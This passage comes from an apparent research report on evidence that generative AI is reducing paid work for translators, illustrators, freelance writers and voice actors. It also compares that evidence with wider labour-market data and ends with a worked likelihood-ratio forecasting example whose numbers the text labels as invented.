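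Replicas also make it harder to distinguish substitution from augmentation. If a narrator's replica reads a book that she would have recorded herself, she keeps the client but loses the studio hours, and whether she is worse off depends on the license fee. NAVA asked in its 2026 questionnaire how much respondents' synthetic voices had earned in 2025, a figure that would be more useful alongside the recording income they lost. British actors have become less hopeful about cloning. The share attracted by it as easy passive income fell from 10 percent to 3 percent in a year, and the share who wanted nothing to do with it rose from 13 percent to 28 percent.

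Some voice actors lose income by refusing jobs that might be used to train AI. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors for *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* and found them reluctant to take jobs training AI voices. One described a television project that the actor and agent turned down because the producers would not promise to keep the recordings out of AI systems. The actor lost income because of AI, but this isn't substitution, since the client still wanted to pay a person.

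### The records that would fill the gap

Platform researchers have paid little attention to voice work. The studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review concentrate on writing, translation, web development and images. Demirci and colleagues put voice jobs in their comparison group, as work that ChatGPT should barely affect. The most common tags in their audio cluster include "Voice Over", "Voice Talent" and "Voice Artist", along with music and sound design. They gave this cluster the AI exposure score of sound engineering technicians, 0.338, compared with 1.170 for writers. That score measures exposure to language models, so it leaves out software that generates speech.

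Audio's average share of all posts rose from 0.90 to 1.07 percent after ChatGPT's release, which shows no sign of a collapse in audio work. If synthetic voices were nonetheless taking audio jobs by July 2023, when the data end, the study would slightly understate the fall in writing, because audio is one of its three comparison clusters. For example, if AI had removed a tenth of audio posts, the 30 percent fall in writing should have been about 33 percent.

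The same data suggest that one large platform could measure demand for voice work well. Clients posted 13,120 audio jobs over about two years. If half were for voice work, that is roughly 3,000 a year, enough to distinguish a year-on-year fall of about 5 percent from chance.

Several companies already hold better records. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) draws on jobs and earnings in more than 130 categories of work. Audible's marketplace could count the hours that authors pay narrators to record, and unions could count paid recording sessions for games and commercials. These figures would need to separate corporate narration from advertising, games and audiobooks, because growth in audiobooks could hide a fall in narration for training videos. The company Voices may have the most revealing data, since it sells both actors' work and AI voice clones. Its records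 could show whether clients who used to hire narrators now buy clones instead, which would be direct evidence of substitution.

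## How do the four trades compare?

The table below gives the best evidence from each trade and grades how strongly it shows AI reducing paid human work. An A requires an official count that agrees with records of demand. A B means platform records agree with workers' accounts, a C means the records conflict, and a D means workers have reported losses but nobody has published records of demand.

| Trade | First dated reports of losses | Best estimate of the fall in demand | Prices | Official series | Strongest counter-evidence | Grade |
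|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | Understanding AI: mid-2023 | Qiao and colleagues: jobs down 9 percent | Financial Times: one subtitler's rate cut from $5 to $1.50 a minute | OEWS: 52,060 employees, including interpreters | OEWS: 500 more employees in May 2025 than in May 2023 | B |
| Illustrators | The Japan Times: May 2023 | Demirci and colleagues: image-related posts down 17 percent | Zhang and colleagues: average offer down 47 percent (corrected) | OEWS: 11,220 employees, including painters and sculptors | Zhang and colleagues: orders up 235 percent (corrected) | C |
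| Freelance writers | Verma and De Vynck: June 2023 | Demirci and colleagues: posts down 30 percent | Demirci and colleagues: maximum budgets up 5.7 percent, including software and engineering jobs | OEWS: 47,940 employees, including novelists | Teutloff and colleagues: no clear fall in jobs longer than three weeks | B |
| Voice actors | NAVA: February 2025 | None | None | None of their own | Audio Publishers Association: AI narration earned 0.03 percent of audiobook revenue | D |

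The falls of 9, 17 and 30 percent can't be used to rank the trades, because Qiao and colleagues counted the jobs that individual translators won, while Demirci and colleagues counted posts, many of which never lead to a hire. Teutloff and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they used one method for two trades. They found that posts for translating Western European languages fell 23 percent and posts for blog writing fell 20 percent, so translators may have lost about as much work as bloggers, though estimates for single categories are less certain than averages.

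Upwork's own figures show a larger drop for writing than for illustration. According to Chin and colleagues, content writing's share of posts fell 31 percent between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while the share for art and illustration fell 11 percent, from 1.24 to 1.10 percent of posts. If all posts fell 19 percent over that year, as Vollna's count suggests, illustration posts fell about 28 percent and writing posts about 44 percent.

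The dates in the table are publication dates, which may be long after the losses began. The date for voice actors is probably late partly because few people were counting. Publication dates can also make old losses look new. MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026) reports that a third of illustrators have lost commissions to AI, but that figure comes from a compilation of surveys going back to 2023.

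### Do rates fall before headcount?

The best evidence for this pattern comes from translators. Agencies have cut freelancers' rates sharply while the number of staff translators has stayed level, but these are different groups of workers.

Among freelancers on platforms, the number of jobs fell first. When Google introduced neural translation, translators on one platform lost earnings without significant changes in price, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. The difference from agency work probably comes from who sets the price. An agency that sends a translator work every week can offer her less for the next job, while a client who needs one document translated can use the software and never post the job.

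The Society of Authors' survey contains a little evidence of lower pay without lost jobs. In Publishers Weekly's figures, the share of translators who earned less is 7 points higher than the share who lost commissions, so at least 7 percent earned less without losing a commission. For illustrators the gap is 11 points. The survey doesn't show whether those people later lost work. Eight percent of translators said they had used AI because a publisher or commissioning organization asked them to, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024).

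Lower rates could later reduce the number of translators by leading some to quit. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* mentions anecdotal reports of translators leaving and claims that subtitling, where platforms have imposed some of the worst conditions, is short of skilled people. If those reports are right, subtitling would be losing workers because of pay even though clients still want them.

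Writers don't fit the pattern, because posts fell steeply while budgets changed little. The evidence on budgets is weaker than it sounds. Teutloff and colleagues estimate that budgets for substitutable work, which includes translation, fell about 12 percent, but the change was not significant, with a range from a 23 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. Applicants per job rose about 22 percent, which would normally push down what freelancers accept, but the study had no data on agreed prices. Even if those prices fell, they fell in the same months as the posts, not earlier.

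Average illustration prices fell on the Chinese commission site, mainly because new clients with small budgets arrived. There is no reliable headcount of illustrators to compare with that fall. Voice actors have no price series or reliable headcount. NAVA lists three ways respondents learned they had lost work to a synthetic voice, but none covers a client who kept the actor and cut the fee.

### Do short and standard jobs go first?

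The evidence for this pattern is better and comes mostly from writing and translation. Teutloff and colleagues split the posts in their substitutable group by how long clients expected the job to take.

| Expected length | Change in posts relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | Down 25 percent |
| 3 to 9 weeks | Down 13 percent |
| 9 to 18 weeks | Down 11 percent |
| 18 to 52 weeks | Down 6 percent |

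The falls get steadily smaller as jobs get longer. Only the fall for the shortest jobs is clearly different from zero, but the gap between it and the fall for the next shortest is small enough to be chance. Longer jobs may therefore have suffered too, but less.

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Posts for real-estate writing fell 52 percent, while posts for fiction, editing and explainer-video scripts did not fall significantly. Translation from less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew also held up better than translation from Western European ones, mainly because language models were better at the European languages rather than because the work was less standard.

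These differences have not lasted everywhere. The data end in September 2023, and by the summer of 2026 Take a Break Fiction Feast had paused commissions and introduced AI for its own stories. ChatGPT also reduced demand for transcreation, which Google's software had not affected. Short and standard work seems to lose demand earlier, but later models can reduce demand for distinctive work too.

Experienced workers do standard jobs too. Experienced translators lost a larger share of their work than others, and Hui and colleagues found that strong past performance didn't protect freelancers. Kim and colleagues found that posts fell disproportionately among the most productive 1 percent of illustrators on Pixiv. The illustrators most exposed to AI avoided the descriptive tags common on AI pictures and drew characters from more franchises, which suggests they saw an advantage in being harder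 to imitate. Earlier research by Lysyakov and Viswanathan, cited by Teutloff and colleagues, found something similar on a design platform, where weaker designers left and stronger ones took on more complex work.

The stock-image site also fits the pattern, since stock pictures are standard by design and human sellers there lost about a third of their sales. The only evidence on voice actors is a vendor's list of likely uses and a few remarks about entry-level work.

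### Does side income go before main income?

The novelists in the University of Cambridge survey seem to support this idea, because some of the income they lost came from other work that supported their novels. But copywriting is side income for a novelist and main income for a copywriter, so if a company replaces both with ChatGPT, only the novelist's loss fits the idea.

None of the surveys compares people who live on a trade with people who do it on the side, as a proper test would. The British voice-over agency's survey comes closest. The share of its respondents who earn nearly all their income from voice work fell, which suggests that full-time voice actors were losing income too, although some may have added other work by choice.

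Pixiv's evidence on commercial illustrators and hobbyists points either way, depending on the comparison, and posts aren't income in any case.

No source separates translators' side work from their main work, and the main CPS tables leave out second jobs. This pattern has not been tested in any of the four trades.

### Why the trades differ

Clients who can judge a machine's output have less reason to pay a person to check it. This would explain why translators, whose clients often can't read the result, complain most about rates, while writers have seen jobs disappear. It doesn't explain how much each trade has lost. If it did, translators would have lost much less than bloggers, and according to Teutloff and colleagues' figures, they didn't.

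Clients can judge a picture or a recorded advertisement themselves, so for illustrators and voice actors the number of jobs should fall more than the pay per job. Trade bodies could easily check this prediction by asking about both.

Some buyers also care who made the work, if they know. Listeners prefer AI music until they find out it is AI, according to the title of an article in ProMarket (2026). Companies rarely say who wrote the text on their websites, so readers' preferences give those writers little protection. But book publishers can tell readers how their books were made, and Kevin Duffy, founder of Bluemoose Books, told the Cambridge researchers that his firm would stamp its covers to show that it doesn't use AI. The novelist Tracy Chevalier worried that readers would still choose cheaper books, as shoppers chose machine-made jumpers over hand-knitted ones.

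Cheaper output can increase the total amount of human work only if buyers want enough more of it. On the Chinese commission site, orders rose to about 3.35 times the number expected without the leak. Artists there did more work overall if each drawing still took more than

1 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 30 percent

of the hours it used to. On the stock-image site, AI sellers took all of the growth and some of the existing sales. Growth therefore helps illustrators who draw to order more than those who sell finished pictures. Freelancers who do AI-related work may also gain, because Chin and colleagues found that hourly contracts for it involved about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days than other contracts. They compared two kinds of contract, though, and didn't measure whether the total amount of work grew.

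The quality of the evidence also differs between the trades. It is best for writers, partly because they find so much work through websites that researchers can copy data from. The D for voice actors grades the evidence, so their losses could still be as large as illustrators'.

### Makridis's study of artists

Artists' pay looks much better in federal data than in the platform records. Christos Makridis's 2026 study in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* tested whether artistic occupations did worse after ChatGPT's release if language models could do more of their tasks. On the AI exposure score he used, music directors and composers rate about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

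He followed these occupations from 2017 to 2024 in two sources, OEWS for employees and the American Community Survey for a wider group that includes the self-employed. He used difference-in-differences, with the less exposed occupations as the comparison group. He also used Gallup's worker panel from 2023 to 2025 to see who used AI and for what.

The working-paper version of *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) reports little evidence that earnings fell in the more exposed occupations, with estimates near zero and sometimes slightly positive. Employment in those occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions of the calculation but not in others. The evidence that hours worked rose is clearer. Artists mostly used AI for ideas and small supporting tasks, which Makridis interprets as a change in their tasks, not replacement. He told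 the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) that the standard errors were high and that the research covers only the early days of the technology.

Several features of the design make a loss hard to detect. Hours in the American Community Survey began rising in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only on 30 November that year, so something else must have started the rise. The pandemic also hit stage performers especially hard. If dancers and actors were still returning to work in 2023, composers' employment would have looked weak by comparison even if AI had no effect. OEWS would also be slow to show a loss, since only three of the six panels behind its May 2024 estimate came after ChatGPT's release.

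The exposure score fits two of the four trades poorly. It measures what language models can do, but image generators threaten illustrators and speech software threatens voice actors. Actors score only 0.18, so voice actors count as less exposed. If AI took their jobs, the more exposed occupations would look better by comparison.

By contrast, 54 percent of the visual artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues said AI had reduced their income. The sample was unusually hostile to AI, and the artists answered at least nine months after Makridis's federal data end.

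Even accurate reports of losses might not show up in his averages. In the Freelance League of Japan's survey, 9.3 percent of respondents had lost between 10 and 50 percent of their income and 2.7 percent had lost more than half. If the first group lost 30 percent on average, the second lost 75 percent, and both had typical incomes to begin with, the average loss across everyone was

0.093 × 30 + 0.027 × 75 ≈ 5 percent.

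His standard errors are large, so his method could easily miss a fall of that size, but given his results, artists' average pay is unlikely to have collapsed by 2024.

Makridis and the artists agree more about which losses come first. Both put lost work ahead of lower pay, while translators describe the reverse at their agencies. In his summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis writes that staffing, contracting and hiring can change before wages do. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 90 percent reported fewer opportunities to earn, far more than reported lower income.

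## Does the wider labor market show the same losses?

In the Current Population Survey, translators, writers, actors and artists made up about 733,000 of the 170.8 million people in the 2025 labor force, or 0.4 percent. Their experience matters to most other workers only if it is an early sign of what will happen to salaried employees. Payroll records now make it possible to check this, and they show one clear decline in employment, among people in their early twenties whose jobs AI could partly do, with much smaller differences among everyone else.

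### Young workers in exposed jobs

ADP processes payroll for about one in six American workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses ADP's records to follow 25,000 firms that stayed with ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, these firms had 4.6 million workers whose occupation ADP had recorded. The lab ranked more than 730 occupations by AI exposure score, split them into five groups, and measured how fast employment in each group has grown since.

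| Age | Most exposed jobs, change per year | Least exposed jobs, change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | Down 3.8 percent | Up 2.0 percent |
| All ages | Up 1.1 percent | Up 2.0 percent |

Over 41 months, these rates add up to a fall in employment of about 12 percent for young workers in the most exposed jobs and a rise of about 7 percent for those in the least exposed. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs is 18 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the least exposed. For workers of all ages, the gap is only 3 percent.

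Both gaps can be true because few workers are that young. The most exposed jobs made up 38.3 percent of the sample in November 2022, and people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent. If young people were as common in exposed jobs as elsewhere, there were about

4,600,000 × 0.383 × 0.074 ≈ 130,000

of them. Growth of 7 percent would have brought them to about 139,500, but a fall of 12 percent left about 114,000. The shortfall is 25,000 people, or half a percent of the sample. A study that looks at all workers together could easily miss it.

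The fall mostly reflects reduced hiring. Someone who was 23 in November 2022 had left the age group by April 2026, so almost everyone in it now is different. Firms can shrink the group by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone.

The lab's sample isn't representative of the country. It contains only employees, and it leaves out firms that opened, closed or changed payroll provider during the five years, so it can't show whether new companies start with fewer staff because they use AI.

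### When did the fall begin?

The dashboard continues the work in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used ADP records up to September 2025. The paper's main test compares young workers in exposed jobs with young workers in less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. If a bank stopped hiring in 2023 because interest rates had risen, and it cut junior analysts and junior cashiers alike, the comparison would cancel out the cut. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs still fell relative to the less exposed group, by 16 percent according to the abstract and 15 log points according to the text. A fall of 15 log points is 14 percent (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). The 16 percent figure is the same gap expressed as the rise in less exposed employment relative to exposed employment.

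The gap also remained after excluding technology firms, and after excluding jobs that people can do from home. The study then used records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where users mostly work alongside the software. Young workers' employment fell in the first group and grew in the second. The 2026 dashboard again shows declines where people hand over tasks, but no clear pattern where they work alongside AI.

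The timing of the losses fits AI less well as a cause. A Brookings review cites two studies, by Iscenko and Curto Millet and by Frank and colleagues, which found that jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates that March. In HRD America's *AI jobs apocalypse?*, Erika McEntarfer, who headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025, points out that hiring had begun to fall more than a year before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that businesses could use with their own data.

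Comparing workers within a firm removes the effect of interest rates only if higher rates hurt all its jobs equally, and they may not. A company short of cash could postpone a new app and the hiring of junior programmers to build it, while its warehouse carries on as before. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by McEntarfer and two colleagues at SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since added further controls, and that with these the decline among young workers is not notable until 2024.

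Whether the drop in freelance work was an early warning depends on when junior hiring began to fall. Job posts for writing and software on freelance platforms had already fallen steeply by mid-2023. If AI started to reduce junior hiring in 2024, the freelance drop came about a year earlier. If junior hiring began to fall in 2022, the freelance drop was not an early warning, and at least part of the decline in junior hiring has a cause other than AI.

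*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, studies the same age group by college major. New graduates from the most AI-exposed majors were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13 percent less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in pay. The two results are compatible because payroll records show the salaries of people who got exposed jobs, while data on majors also include graduates who trained for those jobs but ended up in other work, such as in a shop.

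### Why the Yale study finds stability

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale used the Current Population Survey to look for changes across the whole labor market. As they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they compared how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how it changed in similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady.

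The four trades are too small to show up in this result, as they are in the headline unemployment rate. If a third of all 733,000 translators, writers, actors and artists had left for other occupations, about 0.14 percent of the labor force would have moved. The researchers acknowledge that their method could miss small disruptions, though it would detect a very large one. They also mention writers and translators as possible early signs of wider disruption.

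Unemployment figures are consistent with the Yale study. SIEPR reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. However, the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who couldn't find a programming job, worked in a café and then lost that job counts as an unemployed café worker, which raises unemployment among the least exposed. Someone looking for a first job has no occupation in the data. The figures are therefore good evidence against mass layoffs of programmers, but weak evidence on whether companies still hire beginners.

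Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, writes in *AI and Labor Markets* (2025) that the same survey had led him to expect at most a minimal effect from AI. The payroll records changed his mind about young workers but not about the overall effect.

### Denmark and remote work

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish data to test whether losses are larger at firms that use AI, which can't be done with the American payroll records. They surveyed workers about whether their employers encouraged them to use AI and matched the answers to official records on each firm. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, young Danes in AI-exposed jobs saw the same decline as young Americans, but it was no worse at firms that encouraged AI use than at other firms, which weakens the claim that AI caused it.

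AI could still be responsible. Employers' encouragement is a weak measure of AI use, since staff at firms that don't encourage it can open ChatGPT on their own. AI can also reduce work at a firm other than the one using it. Suppose a Danish insurer encourages its staff to use AI and stops sending documents to a translation agency. The insurer keeps all its employees, but the agency, which never encouraged AI, hires no new translators. The study would record a loss at a firm that had not adopted AI. Most substitution in the four trades happens this way, because the client and the worker seldom belong to the same company.

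In the United States, by contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. They identified adopters from the wording of job ads. Chandar notes that the two groups of firms already differed somewhat before adoption, and a company that advertises for AI specialists may also be reorganizing for other reasons. He suggests that differences in the two countries' institutions, the measures of adoption or the statistical methods could explain the disagreement, and that nobody has tested which.

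Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work. They found that beginners' share of hires fell in AI-exposed jobs, but that exposure to remote work could explain the pattern. The reasoning is that beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so training them takes longer when a team works from home, and employers then prefer people who already know the job.

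Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their result held without jobs that people can do from home. This seems to contradict Lambert and Schindler's finding, but Lambert and Schindler looked at who gets hired, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how many young people are on the payroll. The effects of AI and remote work are also hard to separate, because most jobs that a language model could do consist of handling text on a screen, which people can usually do at home. Researchers have to rely on exceptions such as receptionists, whose work is exposed to AI but must be done on site, and what happens to receptionists may not predict what happens to programmers.

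Remote work can't explain the freelance losses in the same way, because platform freelancers already worked remotely before the pandemic and clients never trained them. So even if Lambert and Schindler are right about staff, freelance writers could still have lost their work to AI. The two declines would then have different causes, and forecasters could learn little about one from the other.

### The 18 occupations that BLS linked to AI

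A November 2024 article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations that AI might affect. They account for about 10 million jobs, according to *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story in the Daily Herald. Employment in these occupations fell 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8 percent. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health industry, employment in the group fell 1.6 percent, the second such fall in a row.

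Leaving out medical secretaries makes the case look stronger than it is. BLS put them on the list, and dropping them after seeing the numbers removes the main counterexample. Dropping a different occupation reverses the result. Customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, which means there were about 2.7 million of them. The 18 occupations together lost only about 20,000 jobs. Without customer service, the other 17 gained

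130,000 − 20,000 = 110,000 jobs,

or about 1.5 percent. The national figures therefore show a large fall in customer service and mixed results elsewhere.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projected a loss of 153,700 customer service jobs over ten years. The bureau's yearly count of employees shows 85 percent of that loss in one year. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the bureau adjusts its projections for new technology conservatively, where there is convincing evidence of a change.

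Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* lists all 18 occupations. They include translators, graphic designers and technical writers, but not writers and authors, illustrators or actors. The table compares employment in May 2024, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National employment and wage data*, with the latest count.

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change | Among the 18 |
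|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | 55,530 | 45,500 | Down 18.1 percent | Yes |
| Merchandise displayers and window trimmers | 192,480 | 165,220 | Down 14.2 percent | No |
| Graphic designers | 214,260 | 197,830 | Down 7.7 percent | Yes |
| Interpreters and translators | 53,360 | 52,060 | Down 2.4 percent | Yes |
| Writers and authors | 47,800 | 47,940 | Up 0.3 percent | No |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 10,000 | 11,220 | Up 12.2 percent | No |
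| Actors | 38,800 | 55,000 | Up 41.8 percent | No |

Chatbots pose little threat to people who arrange shop windows, yet their number fell almost twice as fast as that of graphic designers. Acting gained 16,200 jobs, which AI did not create. Changes of this size happen in OEWS for reasons other than AI, so a single year's fall is weak evidence of an AI effect in any one occupation.

The translators' fall is smaller than the standard error that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for that occupation. The fall among graphic designers is more convincing, because the occupation is large. It may also be bigger than it looks. OEWS pools six panels, and the 2024 and 2025 estimates share four of them, so the whole change comes from replacing the two oldest panels with two new ones. If all panels counted equally, the new pair would have to show

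3 × 16,430 ≈ 49,000

fewer graphic designers than the pair they replaced, a fall of about 23 percent over three years.

The same arithmetic gives 30,000 fewer technical writers, more than half the occupation, which is hard to believe. The three largest falls among the 18 occupations since May 2022 were 26.2, 20.8 and 13.2 percent, and technical writers are not among them. Their number therefore fell by less than 13.2 percent over three years, even though it fell by 18 percent in the last one, so it must have grown by at least 6 percent between 2022 and 2024. A series that jumps like this probably contains a good deal of sampling error, as well as any real loss.

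Since August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has also sorted every occupation into four levels of AI exposure. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), the bureau warns that these levels are not forecasts and that most of the measures behind them leave out image and video generation. Like the score Makridis used, they are therefore poor guides to illustrators' exposure.

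### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Companies that announce layoffs increasingly name AI as a cause, according to SIEPR. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reports more than 150,000 layoffs in October 2025, about 50,000 of them attributed to AI, and adds that it is too soon to tell how much AI is to blame. A third would be a surprisingly high share, since only 5 percent of firms in Census Bureau data cited by SIEPR reported that AI had affected their employment at all, and as many reported gains as losses. Like workers' testimony, employers' statements are much better evidence that jobs ended than of why. A translator who loses a client often doesn't know the reason, while an employer usually knows why it cut jobs but may have a motive to give a different reason.

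Some employers have reason to blame AI too often. The Brookings review points out that a chief executive can take more pride in attributing layoffs to AI than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. SIEPR adds that some companies cut staff to free up cash for investment in AI. These companies could truthfully mention AI when announcing layoffs, even if no software had taken over anyone's work. McEntarfer suggests looking at who lost their jobs. Removing a layer of managers is ordinary cost-cutting, whereas AI should eliminate particular roles in particular teams.

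Other employers have reason to say nothing, because customers and remaining staff may resent a company that replaces people with software. The startup that laid off the copywriter Olivia Lipkin, for example, never told her that its managers thought ChatGPT was cheaper. A company that doesn't replace people who leave has no layoffs to announce, and human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects show up more in avoided hiring and merged roles than in layoffs. Companies that stop using freelancers don't announce it either, so counts of announced layoffs miss all of the freelancers' losses in the four trades.

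The overall job market shows no sign of mass displacement. Unemployment held steady at 4.3 percent in May 2026, when employers added 172,000 jobs, according to HRD America. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Guy Berger (2026) saw mounting evidence by late September that the year's recovery had regained some momentum. Unemployment can stay low while hiring stalls, because people who already have jobs keep them, but new job seekers then struggle to find work. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR.

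### From freelance work to salaried work

The best reason to treat freelancers as a guide to the wider labor market is that clients can respond to a new tool immediately. Suppose AI reduces the number of writers a company needs from 100 to 80. If the writers are freelancers, the company can order a fifth less work the next month. If they are employees and ten leave each year, it can reach 80 in two years without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. In the first year, headcount falls by a tenth, but hiring falls from ten people to none.

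Hiring is therefore the part of salaried work that most resembles freelancing. An employer can decide not to hire a graduate without paying severance or breaking a promise, just as a client can decide not to post a job without paying anything. If freelance losses carry over to salaried work, they should appear first in entry-level hiring, then in the number of employees, and last in layoffs. The payroll records fit this order so far, although remote work and higher interest rates would also hurt beginners first.

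Firing costs also give employers a reason to find other work for staff whose old tasks have gone, while a freelancer's clients have no such reason. Some of the work that freelancers lose may go to employees. For example, a marketing manager who drafts product descriptions with ChatGPT has replaced a freelance copywriter and made herself more useful to her employer. Stevens found that firms that had relied on freelance marketplaces mostly stopped using them. Another Ramp study, cited by SIEPR, found that employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI for business use. Growing firms buy more of everything, including AI, so AI may not have caused the growth. Still, a company that drops its freelancers won't necessarily dismiss its staff soon after.

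Salaried jobs also consist of many tasks. If AI can draw a logo, a freelancer hired to draw it loses the whole job. A staff designer who spends 40 percent of her time on such drawing still has to brief printers, check the website and sit in meetings. A company with ten such designers might manage with six. If she is the only designer, the company can't cut 40 percent of her position, so it will probably keep her and give her more to do. Job losses in large teams doing similar work should therefore follow freelance losses more closely than losses among people who are the only ones in their role.

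Remote delivery also makes freelancers easier to replace. The client sends a brief and gets back a file, as they would with a chatbot, so they don't have to reorganize anything else to switch. Some salaried jobs are similar. Customer service staff answer separate questions, often in writing, and junior programmers often work through lists of small, well-described tasks. The Stanford lab reports substantial declines among young workers in these two jobs. Hospital interpreters and creative directors work differently, so we can learn little about them from a fall in posts on Upwork.

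Comparing freelancers with employees in the same occupation gives little support, up to May 2025, to the idea that freelance losses spread to employees. Freelance writing posts fell steeply, but the estimated number of staff writers was level between 2024 and 2025. Graphic designers are the exception, with losses among both freelancers and staff. The staff estimates pool several panels, however, which would hide much of any recent fall. For now, freelance records are a better guide to the prospects of young people applying for their first writing or coding job than to those of older workers who already have one.

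## How can the signals be combined into a forecast?

To use the evidence from the four trades, a forecaster has to turn it into a probability that can later be checked against what happens. One way to do this has six steps.

1. Write down an outcome that someone will measure, and the date.
2. Set a starting probability from how official counts have moved in the past.
3. Use workers' testimony to identify the task that clients have stopped buying, and the reason.
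4. Check platform and price records for that task.
5. Correct the fast figures against each new official count.
6. Score the forecast once the date has passed.

### Choosing the outcome

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies how much work AI will take, whose, and by when, which "AI will take translators' work" does not. A better forecast is that the OEWS estimate for May 2028 will be 46,850 or fewer interpreters and translators, at least 10 percent below the 52,060 of May 2025. BLS would publish that estimate in 2029.

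May 2028 is the first yearly estimate that will share no survey panel with May 2025, so old answers would no longer hide a fall. The threshold of 10 percent guards against chance. The count of translators had a relative standard error of 2.7 percent in 2023, so the difference between two separate estimates has one of about

√2 × 2.7 ≈ 3.8 percent.

Sampling error alone would seldom produce a fall of 10 percent, but it could easily produce one of 3 percent.

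The forecast also needs a rule for changes in the occupation codes, which the government revised in 2010 and 2018. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics scored its projections for 2012 to 2022, it kept only the occupations whose codes matched one to one.

This outcome covers only employees. A forecaster who cares about freelancers needs a different one, such as the number of translation contracts on a particular platform in 2027. The same evidence may support very different probabilities for the two outcomes.

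### Updating by likelihood ratio

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the forecaster looks through past OEWS estimates and finds that 20 percent of occupations of this size lost a tenth of their employees over three years. That is the prior, the probability before she considers any early signal. Updating is easier with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

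0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.

She then reads translators' accounts, several of which describe agencies that moved technical manuals to post-editing and cut the rate per word. From these, she decides to look at rates and contracts for technical translation and to ignore interpreting. She couldn't narrow her search this much with an AI exposure score. The Bureau of Labor Statistics rates whole occupations, and three of the five sources behind its exposure categories are based on AI abilities from mid-2023 or earlier.

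A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that the official count will fall by a tenth.

| Signal | Chance of seeing it if the count will fall | Chance of seeing it if the count won't fall | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators report losing work | 90 percent | 60 percent | 1.5 |
| Platform contracts fall relative to comparable work | 75 percent | 25 percent | 3 |
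| Rates per word fall | 60 percent | 30 percent | 2 |

Testimony gets the lowest ratio because, given the biases in who answers, some translators would probably report losses either way. The forecaster multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

0.25 × 1.5 × 3 × 2 = 2.25.

To turn odds back into a probability, she divides them by one plus themselves. The result is 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or 69 percent.

She also has to count signals that fail to appear, because a forecaster who updates only on bad news will predict a collapse in almost every trade. If platform contracts had held steady, the ratio would have been 25 ÷ 75, or a third. Testimony and steady contracts together would give odds of 0.25 × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.125, or a probability of 11 percent, which is below the prior.

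### Signals that repeat one another

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each signal adds new information, and these three overlap. When job posts on a platform fall for any reason, freelancers compete for less work, accept lower rates and then complain.

Suppose that, among trades where platform contracts have already fallen, rates fall in 80 percent of those that go on to lose staff and in 60 percent of those that don't. The ratio for falling rates drops from 2 to about 1.33. Suppose also that translators always report losses once contracts and rates have both fallen, whatever happens to staff jobs later. Their testimony then has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing. The joint ratio is

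3 × 1.33 × 1 ≈ 4,

which gives odds of 1, or a probability of 50 percent. The evidence is the same as before, but counting the overlap lowers the forecast by 19 points.

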